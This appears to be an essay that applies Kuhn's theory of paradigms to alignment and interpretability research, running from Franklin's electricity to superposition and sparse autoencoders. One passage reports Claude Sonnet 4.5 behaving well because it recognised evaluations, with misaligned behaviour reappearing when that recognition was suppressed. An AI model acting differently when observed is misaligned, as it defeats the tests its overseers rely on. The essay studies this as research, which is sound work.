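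Theorems about idealised cases can mislead in a different way, because they are often beyond dispute. In the middle of the eighteenth century Jean d'Alembert proved that a body moving steadily through a frictionless fluid meets no resistance. The mathematics is right, but real water resists a moving boat, and the theorem gave engineers little help in calculating that resistance. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that even slight friction matters a great deal in a thin layer next to the body's surface, and a good part of modern aerodynamics extends that idea. D'Alembert's theorem had lacked a worked route from the ideal case to a real one, as *f* = *ma* does for a student who has not yet done any problems.

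Agreeing on vocabulary is also useful, but a field can do it and still be divided into schools. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, a diagnostic manual that defined most mental disorders by their symptoms and left their causes aside. Psychiatrists who disagreed about what causes depression could now agree on which patients had it. That made their studies easier to compare, but it didn't end their disagreement. Kuhn had warned in 1970 that social scientists badly misunderstood him if they thought they could improve their fields by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles.

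New journals and institutes are weaker evidence still. Kuhn thought that by his time they had acquired a prestige of their own, which gives a group reason to want them whether or not it has a paradigm. For example, a group of scholars in London founded the Society for Psychical Research in 1882 to investigate telepathy and apparitions. It has published a journal since 1884, but other sciences have not built on its results.

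The most troublesome imitation is a field that has a model to copy, problems to work on and a growing number of adherents, but whose researchers haven't checked that the model gives any real insight. Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who wrote one of the essays in Lakatos and Musgrave, worried about researchers who follow a fashion and imitate one another in this way. She thought this was happening all around her in the newer sciences, especially where people could use computers to look efficient. Of the six tests, the one about prediction is the best defence, but it can take a long time to apply. Masterman could only hope that bad lines of research eventually collapse.

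### The dispute between Wentworth and Kwa

Alignment researchers have drawn opposite advice from Kuhn. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), by John Wentworth, who works independently on the theory of agents, gives one version. He starts from the premise that alignment lacks the right "frames", or ways of thinking about the problem, as well as the answers. Each researcher therefore has to build the subject up from its foundations, as Kuhn's writers on optics did. Readers will not share the researcher's starting points, so without a good deal of explanation they cannot engage usefully with the work, and funders will not pay for it. He also holds that explanation spreads ideas through the field and is a necessary step towards a paradigm. He concludes that researchers should expect to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools, agenda and strategy.

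Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. For Kwa, a paradigm is an approach that has proved itself by solving problems the whole group considers important, including people who favour other approaches. It does not emerge from schools explaining themselves to one another until they settle on an average of their views. He therefore argues that researchers should talk to other schools mainly to find out which problems those schools care about, and then use their own frames to attack those problems. The aim is work that people generally recognise as impressive. Kwa allows that researchers must first develop their frames far enough to solve something.

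Kuhn's account of how paradigms arise supports Kwa. Kuhn treats the endless restating of fundamentals as a symptom of having no paradigm, and says that electricians stopped doing it once they had one. He nowhere says that enough restating will produce a paradigm. That counts against the last of Wentworth's premises, but not against the others. In 1970 Kuhn wrote that constant criticism and the search for alternatives is the best strategy available to a field with no detailed framework to guide it, although it will not produce progress of the kind seen in physics. That strategy requires someone to explain the alternatives.

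Kuhn said he had no method to offer for turning a proto-science into a science and did not believe one existed. He wrote that maturity comes most surely "to those who know how to wait".

Wentworth and Kwa are closer in practice than they look. Wentworth also tells newcomers to ask what the field's most important problems are and how they will solve them, questions he takes from the mathematician Richard Hamming. The two disagree about who decides what is important. Wentworth wants people who can pick out the key problems from their own perspective, while Kwa wants other schools to supply the problems. Wentworth thinks it a very promising sign if existing work looks wrong to a newcomer in a way that most readers would miss.

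Both policies have drawbacks. Researchers who trust their own judgement may solve a problem that nobody else faces, and one commenter on Wentworth's post warned newcomers that good new ideas may attract little interest. Researchers who defer to the existing schools inherit any mistakes those schools have made about the problem. If the current frames are inadequate, as Wentworth thinks, this is a serious objection to Kwa's advice.

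### Does every school have to be impressed?

Kwa suggested looking for problems that would matter to people in each of five clusters of alignment research. That is more than Kuhn required. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the successful work attracts most of the next generation, and the older schools gradually disappear. Some of their members convert, and the profession stops reading those who never do. Franklin reported that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

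A founding achievement in Kuhn's sense must also do more than impress researchers, who can admire a result from another school without changing their own work. Gray's discovery, Brahe's measurements and d'Alembert's theorem were all impressive, but they weren't founding achievements in this sense.

A more serious difficulty for Kwa's advice is that the schools may have no acute problem in common. Kuhn's early writers on optics were roughly in that position. But Kuhn also says that the group "has come to recognize" certain problems as acute, so a new one could still emerge. Electricians who thought of electricity as a fluid had the idea of bottling it, which may not have occurred to anyone else. The result was the Leyden jar, which unintentionally gave rival schools a problem they could not ignore.

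Masterman described another way out. She thought psychology and the social sciences had too many paradigms rather than none. Each technique defined a small field in which researchers made steady local progress while still arguing about the fundamentals of the larger subject. She thought this ends when someone finds a deeper and cruder paradigm that absorbs the others or makes them collapse. Her description fits alignment fairly well, since interpretability, oversight and behavioural experiments are separate and often quite advanced traditions. But it offers little practical guidance, because she believed people can tell such a paradigm from one more line of research only in hindsight.

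Alignment's schools may already share an acute problem. Judging by researchers' answers to the surveys, the most likely one is how to tell whether a capable model is deceiving the people who oversee it. But schools that share a problem can disagree about what would solve it. A theorist who expects future systems to defeat today's tests, for example, will not accept good results on current models as a solution.

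Kuhn adds that a new paradigm defines the field more narrowly, and that people whose work does not fit must continue alone or join another group. This usually does little harm; students of heat, for example, could leave the warmth of dung heaps for later. Alignment researchers are less free to postpone problems. If the first result to unite them confined the field to models whose work people can still check, the problem of overseeing more capable systems would remain, and fewer people might be working on it.

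## How a result wins adherents

Researchers seldom leave a school because they lost an argument with a rival one. Kuhn thought stubbornness was only part of the reason. Two people who disagree about a mathematical proof share premises and rules, so they can retrace the steps until one of them recognizes a mistake and has to concede. Members of rival schools can't do that because they disagree about the premises. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* applies this reasoning mainly to mature fields that are replacing one paradigm with another, but Kuhn thought each early school had something like a paradigm of its own, so the reasoning should apply to early schools too.

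### Arguments that need no shared premises

Schools often disagree about what a theory has to explain. Many of Newton's readers expected a theory of motion to give the cause of the attraction between bodies, as the theories of Aristotle and Descartes had tried to do, but Newton's theory only described the attraction. Readers who rejected it for that reason made no logical error, though later physicists dropped that requirement. Rival schools may also use the same word differently. Kuhn points out that people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves took "earth" to mean, in part, something that stays still.

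Franklin and Nollet were in much the same position. Nollet's supporters could fairly complain that Franklin's theory, unlike Nollet's, left the repulsion between negatively charged bodies unexplained, and Franklin's supporters could fairly reply that Nollet had no good explanation of the Leyden jar. Neither theory included a rule for deciding which failure was worse.

Some results get past this difficulty. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn says each group can usually point to a few findings that both groups describe in the same words but only one can explain. With the jar, for example, everyone could agree that it charges in the hand of someone standing on the floor and fails to charge on wax. An electrician who doubted that electricity was a fluid could still try Franklin's bookkeeping on a new arrangement of jars, see that it gave the right answer, and start using it. Kuhn imagines such a person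 thinking that the other side is clearly doing something right and that he must learn how. Kuhn adds that newcomers react this way most easily because they have no older vocabulary to give up.

This is still persuasion by argument, and Kuhn counted the Leyden jar among the arguments for Franklin's theory. Unlike most arguments between schools, this kind does not require the listener to accept the theory first.

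A new theory is most persuasive when it correctly predicts something it wasn't designed to explain. When Augustin Fresnel proposed that light is a wave, his opponent Siméon Poisson worked out that there should then be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk. This seemed absurd, but the spot was there, and French resistance to the wave theory quickly collapsed. Kuhn considered such cases extremely rare. A new approach has usually solved only a few problems when it first appears, and supporters of the older one can reasonably expect to solve those too. People who switch early are therefore betting that the new approach will solve problems neither side has solved, and Kuhn called this faith. Some switch because they find the new theory more elegant. They are often wrong, but without a few such people nobody would develop a new approach far enough to persuade the rest.

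Kuhn also came to distinguish persuasion from conversion. Some physicists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age accepted it completely but never learned to think in it. They could use the theory, but they relied on younger colleagues who did think in it. A survey that asks researchers whether they accept a result would count such people as adherents, although few of them would do much to extend it.

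### How Franklin's theory spread

According to *Franklin's Autobiography*, members of the Royal Society who heard his letters on electricity did not think them worth printing, and some laughed at the suggestion that lightning is electrical. But John Fothergill, a London physician, advised printing them. Collinson gave them to a magazine publisher, who issued them as a separate pamphlet with a preface by Fothergill. A copy reached the French naturalist Buffon, who persuaded Thomas-François Dalibard to translate it.

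Franklin had proposed using a tall pointed rod to find out whether storm clouds are electrified. In May 1752 Dalibard's rod at Marly, a village outside Paris, gave sparks during a storm while Dalibard was away. A lecturer named De Lor soon got the same result at his own house. After the king and court had watched what De Lor called the "Philadelphia Experiments", fashionable Paris came to see them too. Experimenters elsewhere in Europe built rods, and one of them, Georg Richmann in St Petersburg, died when lightning came down his apparatus.

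Nollet accepted the result of these experiments without giving up any of his own theory. He was writing to William Watson in London about them by 6 June 1752. At first he wanted confirmation, but in *Lettres sur l'Electricité* (1753) he wrote that further observations by a French colleague had satisfied him, and that he now considered it certain that thunder is electrical. He could keep his theory because thunder could be electrical whether a cloud was sending out Nollet's jets or carrying Franklin's surplus. His response suggests that the experiments did not establish Franklin's theory "in the most convincing manner", although an old account that History Moments (2013) reprints concludes that they did.

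The rest of Nollet's book, mostly letters to Franklin, defended his own system and denied both Franklin's experiments and his conclusions. Franklin says that Nollet had at first refused to believe the work came from America and supposed that enemies in Paris had made it up. Franklin began a reply but abandoned it, reasoning that anyone could repeat his experiments and that if they failed, no defence would save them. He also noticed that much of one of Nollet's letters rested on a mistranslation. His results still had a defender in Jean-Baptiste Le Roy, a member of the French Academy of Sciences, who argued with Nollet on his behalf.

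Beccaria, Franklin's Italian supporter, took up electricity partly because he was worried about his job. According to the Linda Hall Library, he became a professor at Turin in 1748 over complaints from rival factions that he was not qualified. When his patron heard about Marly, he told Beccaria to make the new field his own and silence the critics. Beccaria had a full treatise on Franklin's theory in print by 1753. In a letter to Dalibard of June 1755, Franklin called it one of the best works on the subject in any language, though he disagreed with it about waterspouts. Beccaria was still sending Franklin new experiments at the end of 1759, seven years after he started, and worry about his job does not explain that well.

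John Canton, who repeated the lightning experiment in England, was in his thirties in 1752, as were Beccaria and Le Roy. Nollet was 51. This fits Kuhn's view that a new approach recruits mainly from the next generation, although three people are a small sample. Franklin was 46 but new to the subject, and Kuhn thought that being new to a field, like being young, could free people from its habits.

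Franklin's remark that Nollet lived to be the last of his sect also comes from the *Autobiography*. He wrote it more than thirty years after the dispute, which he had won. He claimed that Europe's philosophers "universally adopted" his doctrine, without mentioning how freely they altered it.

Franklin's style of explanation may also have helped him win adherents. The historian Riskin argued in 1998 that Franklin's science was so popular in France because it explained events by supposing purposes in nature. This appealed to the Physiocrats, economic thinkers who wanted to apply the methods of natural philosophy to society. If she is right, some of Franklin's French admirers liked the style of his explanations more than their success in explaining the Leyden jar.

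The timing is also a problem for Kuhn. Franklin explained the Leyden jar in 1747, but few people noticed, and he credited his book's sudden fame to the lightning experiment. Perhaps lightning brought him readers and the jar then gave them a reason to adopt his theory. That would be consistent with Kuhn's claim about the jar, and it would explain why Nollet accepted the lightning result but kept his own theory. This is partly guesswork, though, because Franklin does not say which experiment changed anyone's mind.

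### Shared values

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay from the 1970s, Kuhn answered philosophers who had taken his talk of faith and conversion to mean that scientists have no good reasons for changing theories. Scientists in every school, he wrote, want much the same things from a theory. It should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with experiment. It should be consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories in neighbouring fields. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the facts it was designed for. It should be simple, meaning that it brings order to facts that would otherwise look unrelated. And it should be fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to connections they had missed.

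These criteria do not settle every choice, because they can conflict and people can apply each of them in more than one way. In the late eighteenth century, for example, chemists could not choose between the oxygen and phlogiston theories on accuracy alone. Lavoisier's oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which supporters of the older phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another so much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory didn't, so chemists had to decide which of these explanations mattered more.

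The choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus was harder still. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time used a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how pumps work. Simplicity depended on what an astronomer wanted to do. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system. But Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, such as why it sometimes seems to go backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared about explaining the pattern simply, while most working astronomers had more use for simpler calculations.

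Kuhn thought this disagreement was useful because it spreads risk. Most new theories are wrong, so a field would never finish anything if all its members adopted each one, but it would never find out which ones were right if nobody did.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science, has argued that shared criteria are even less help than Kuhn thought. Suppose that accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, that simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and that scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote among the criteria produces no winner. Kenneth Arrow proved, in the case of elections, that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Okasha concluded that the scientific virtues cannot determine the choice at all. *Objectivity, ambiguity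 and theory choice* replies that the problem disappears if we take seriously the personal element that Kuhn described. Okasha's argument also treats the criteria as giving only rankings. A researcher who can say that A is far more accurate than B and only slightly less simple has more information for choosing between them.

The philosopher John Norton objects to calling accuracy a "value". In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* he points out that two people can hold opposite values without either being mistaken, whereas if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Calling accuracy a value therefore suggests that scientists are free to do without it. Kuhn thought it vital that scientists learn to care about accuracy and the rest, and that their fields would develop very differently if they stopped. But Norton is right that the word makes Kuhn easy to misread, and Kuhn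 spent years trying to correct that misreading.

### Lakatos and the bandwagon

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos made the best-known version of the charge in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave. He argued that if every paradigm brings its own standards, no standard remains for showing that the new one is better. On that view, a change of paradigm is a "bandwagon effect" and "a matter for mob psychology". In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* he called it a "mystical conversion".

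Kuhn replied that people in a mob have abandoned the values they normally share, whereas scientists who change theories still value accuracy, scope and the other qualities they looked for before. If scientists did behave like a mob, he said, their science would be beyond saving. He mentioned Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics became official doctrine in Soviet biology under Stalin. Kuhn also denied that scientists can agree on any theory they like and then enforce it, because not every theory can be made to fit nature.

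This is a good answer to the word "mob" but a weaker one to "bandwagon". People can keep all their scientific values and still join a movement because able colleagues have joined it. That is often a sensible way to choose what to work on, but if most adherents reason like this, their large number may reflect the judgement of only the first few.

Lakatos wanted a test that does not depend on how many people are convinced. He applied it to a "research programme", a series of theories that develop the same basic idea. A new theory replaces an old one if it predicts facts that the old theory made improbable or ruled out, explains everything that the old theory successfully explained, and at least some of its new predictions come true. A programme is "progressive" if its changes keep leading to new facts, and "degenerating" if its supporters only patch it up after each surprise. Finding more examples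 of what a theory already says is not progress, as when someone who believes that all swans are white finds another white swan.

Aepinus's air condenser does well on this test, because Franklin's claim that glass was special had ruled it out. The lightning experiment does less well, because nothing in Nollet's theory made electrified clouds unlikely. Franklin's theory also fails Lakatos's second condition if Nollet's explanation of repulsion counts as a success, because it did not preserve that success. In that case, electricians who switched to Franklin's theory in the 1750s did so too early.

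The test is also slow. Lakatos wrote that no single experiment can instantly overthrow a programme and that critics should treat young programmes leniently. Around 1970, he was still unsure whether Enrico Fermi's work on the neutrino had been progressive or degenerating between 1936 and 1950. Kuhn objected that scientists can't wait for hindsight before choosing what to work on. The test is therefore of limited use for choosing a research topic, but it is a reasonable way to check afterwards whether a popular approach deserved its following.

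### Adherents won by money, jobs and fashion

Kuhn acknowledged in his preface that he had left social and economic conditions almost entirely out of his book, and said he did not think they would change his main theses. But he allowed that a scientist's reputation can matter. The British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh as the work of a crank when his name was accidentally left off, then accepted it with profuse apologies when his name was restored.

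Lakatos separated the reasoned part of a science's development from the outside influences on it, and called the study of those influences "external history". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes his view that no theory of rationality will explain why Mendelian genetics disappeared in Soviet Russia. Milder influences are common. Researchers move into a topic because a funder has announced grants, a company is hiring, someone offers free computing power, or everyone at the last conference was talking about it.

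None of this shows that the work is bad, and money often follows a good result. The Royal Society gave Franklin a gold medal and a free membership only after Canton had confirmed the lightning experiment. But once a field has funding, the number of researchers or papers doesn't show how many people the result convinced and how many came for the grants.

If members of other schools were using a result before there was any money in it, the result probably attracted them. An established researcher who abandons a funded project to switch is better evidence of this than a student taking a first job, because the researcher gives something up. Unfortunately, Kuhn expected a founding achievement to recruit students, so either the result or the money could explain an influx of them.

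The best evidence that a result has won adherents comes when a funder or employer drops the topic. If researchers elsewhere carry on with it, they must have a reason other than that support. Another test is to read a sample of the papers that cite the result and check how much of each would still hold if the result were false. A paper that only mentions the result in its introduction would lose a sentence, while one that builds on it might have to be withdrawn.

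These checks matter a good deal for alignment because a few AI companies employ many of the researchers and control the most capable models. Newcomers often enter through training programmes, where an experienced researcher supervises them on a project that is usually close to the supervisor's own work. If forty people take up a new method, but thirty are on one company's team and eight are trainees supervised by people at that company, leaving only two with no connection to it, that is closer to three independent decisions than to forty. Departures call for the same caution, since a manager can reassign a team without anyone having refuted its method. Interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They lost enthusiasm for them within a few years,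 but headcounts alone would be a poor guide to what they had learned.

Franklin's readers could check his explanation with a bottle, some water and a piece of wire, an advantage that many alignment researchers lack. Outsiders have to trust a company's report of an experiment on its unreleased model, and those who adopt the conclusions may be responding mainly to the company's reputation. If the same experiment works on models that anyone can download, researchers in other schools can repeat it on their own budgets and try it on problems they already have.

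## A theory of how networks store concepts: superposition

In the late 2010s, researchers studying an image-recognition network found a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Some neurons were easy to understand because they responded only to one thing, such as curves or dogs' heads. But many seemed to respond to two or more unrelated things, and researchers called these neurons polysemantic. They were a problem for interpretability, as the Leyden jar was for Nollet, because anyone hoping to explain a network one neuron at a time had no good way to describe a neuron that responded to both cats and cars.

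Superposition became the leading explanation. It is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activity at any moment is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. A concept is then a direction in that space, a particular mixture of neurons. Only 500 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles. If the layer uses more than 500 directions, most of its neurons will take part in several concepts and look polysemantic.

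Superposition is the candidate most like Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, because it accounts for a specific puzzle and suggests what to do next.

### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic and Harvard, trained very small networks to find out when superposition pays. The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, called features, which stand for the concepts a real network might need to store. Each feature is often 0, meaning absent, and otherwise takes a random value up to 1. The more often features are absent, the sparser they are. Real concepts are sparse too, since most photographs contain no cat. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is less than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

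*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W* is a grid of adjustable numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns. Column *i*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ reads each feature back out along its own direction. The constants in *b* are adjustable too, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the average of

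Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* costs.

Before the ReLU, the reading for feature *j* is

|*W*ⱼ|²*x*ⱼ + Σ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from whatever else is present. Interference disappears if the directions are at right angles, but then only *m* features fit. Storing an extra one helps whenever it turns up, at the price of distorting the readings of others.

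In Elhage and colleagues' simplest example, a network has two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features are always present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

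Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart and the others 144°, so one feature adds a little to its neighbours' readings and subtracts a lot from the other two. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and each constant in *b* is −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, its own reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours' readings are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The other two readings are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0, and the network has recovered all five feature values from two numbers.

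| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and reports one that isn't. If each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8% of inputs, so such mistakes are rare enough to tolerate. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs, and the network does better by storing fewer features properly. The ReLU is also essential, because it removes the negative interference. Without it, the network keeps only the most important features, however sparse the features are.

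The theory explains why polysemantic neurons could exist and when they should. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy model themselves. A real network comes with no list of features, and the toy model gives no rule for finding one.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network has packed its concepts together in this way, researchers should be able to unpack them, because only a few are active at once. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. It turns the network's activity *a* into a long list of strengths *f*, one for each item in its dictionary and most of them zero, and rebuilds *a* by adding up the items' directions *d*ᵢ in those strengths. Training minimises

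|*a* − Σ*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + λΣ*f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many items at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons, and got more than 4,000 dictionary items, which they also called features. Some responded only to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences. A human rater scored samples of neurons and features from 0 to 14 for how well an explanation fitted them. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

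A year later Adly Templeton and colleagues did the same to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, though they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature corresponded to something the model uses.

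### Normal science, for a while

The next few years of work looked a lot like normal science. The penalty on *f*, for instance, pushes training to make every feature weaker than it should be. Researchers called this shrinkage, and several groups fixed it with different designs, which they could compare by how accurately each rebuilt the activity at a given sparsity. A dictionary with millions of entries is too large for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that writes the labels with a language model and then scores them. The original toy model had unlimited training data, and *Superposition memorization and double descent* studied what happens when data are limited and networks start to memorise. Later Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tried to give a principled account of why superposition arises, which they thought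 was still missing.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said the specialty had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out a joint list of problems to work on from people at AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, something writers on optics before Newton could hardly have produced.

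But some of the problems were not like puzzles with solutions. Lee Sharkey, the first author of that list, collected the worst of them in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). The best known is feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, in a small dictionary and three in a larger one. In feature absorption, which is odder, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may fail to respond to the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" responds instead. Features from large dictionaries are not basic units either. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues broke one for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

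Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Sharkey notes that nobody has a general way to tell where such a feature begins and ends. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that sparse autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, and proposes that networks also store information about how features combine.

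Sharkey suspects that many of these troubles come from the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature". That seems right, and superposition compares poorly with Newton's gravity in this respect. Newton's theory implied that there was one number to measure, and his successors' measurements converged on it. The simplest reading of superposition likewise implied that a network has a definite set of features, but the set researchers found kept changing with the size of the dictionary.

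### Google DeepMind's tests

Everyone could agree that more accurate rebuilding was better, but nobody knew how accurate it had to be. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, which was to detect harmful intent in messages to a chatbot. They compared the usual tool, a linear probe, with probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer.

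The sparse probes coped worse than the ordinary probe with messages unlike the training examples. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts ought to be harder to mislead. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar messages. A probe restricted to one feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on new messages of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders specifically on chat data closed about half the gap.

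This counts against sparse autoencoders more than against superposition. A linear probe works only if harmful intent corresponds to something like a direction in the model's activity, which is part of the superposition hypothesis. The autoencoders were disappointing because their directions were no better than the one you get from labelled examples.

In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thought they would have progressed faster if they had measured something other than how well the autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations. They now start from a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for a real safety goal, and try the simplest methods first.

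Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising tests, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders did no better here than this simple method, but they still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring a model when you don't know what you are looking for.

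Commenters disagreed about whether the change was wise. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who must justify each project by its payoff will miss discoveries as important as theirs. Another quoted Kuhn's remark about solving problems that a group recognises as acute, and thought that solving proxy tasks proves a field has a paradigm. That may be true, but a method can do well on an agreed test and still give other researchers nothing to extend, as the record-breaking benchmark scores show.

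### Was the evidence misread?

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced many people to superposition. In October 2026 he took much of it back in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the famous examples of polysemantic neurons had ordinary causes and that researchers can study neurons directly without first decomposing them.

Much of Cammarata's evidence concerns InceptionV1, the image network in which he and Chris Olah had found their examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and now finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims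 AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

*Zoom In* had also shown a car feature apparently spreading into several dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata re-examined the example and found that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. He knows of no other published example that would fit.

He then looked at language models. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, classified about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) as having one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on new jobs during training that develop from its earlier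 ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The "iy" example shows how hard the percentages are to interpret. The two jobs are obviously related once you know the history, but a rater who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might well call them unrelated. A generous rater, though, can find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata says the figures depend on where you set the thresholds, and treats them as a rough guide. It would help to show raters pairs of jobs without saying which came from the same neuron, and see whether they rate the same-neuron pairs as more closely related.

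His experiment with network size is stronger evidence. He trained versions of InceptionV1 that varied 300-fold in size. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room, the smaller versions should have done this more. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds.

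Even if he is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished superposition from neurons responding to several concepts. Two concepts can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45° to two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts without any superposition. Conversely, each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons that write their results into a shared space of 5,120 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap even if each neuron responds to only one concept. Whether that counts as storing more concepts than there is room for depends on whether each neuron represents a separate concept, which can't be settled without the missing definition of a feature.

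Other researchers' reactions ranged from calling the essay the most important AI paper of the year to dismissing it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall view much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken it too far and plans to publish technical results on modern language models.

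If many researchers now follow Cammarata, it may be hard to tell why. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer.

### Translating activity into English

Anthropic has meanwhile developed a method that needs no dictionary. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described training one copy of a model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second copy to turn the text back into the activation. They reward the first copy when the second rebuilds the activation accurately:

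*L* = average of |*h* − AR(*z*)|²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* the text and AR the second copy. The idea is that the text must contain the relevant information if AR can reconstruct the activation from it. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries of the passages the model was reading. After that stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in activations, and after the full training, 60–80%.

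They used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, which led them to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They also edited a translation, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse", and fed the difference back into the model, which changed the poem as intended about half the time.

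The translations contain errors. For example, they can name a particular king when the passage mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is more critical, arguing that you can't trace which part of an activation produced which words, and that the translator may invent the thoughts you are trying to monitor.

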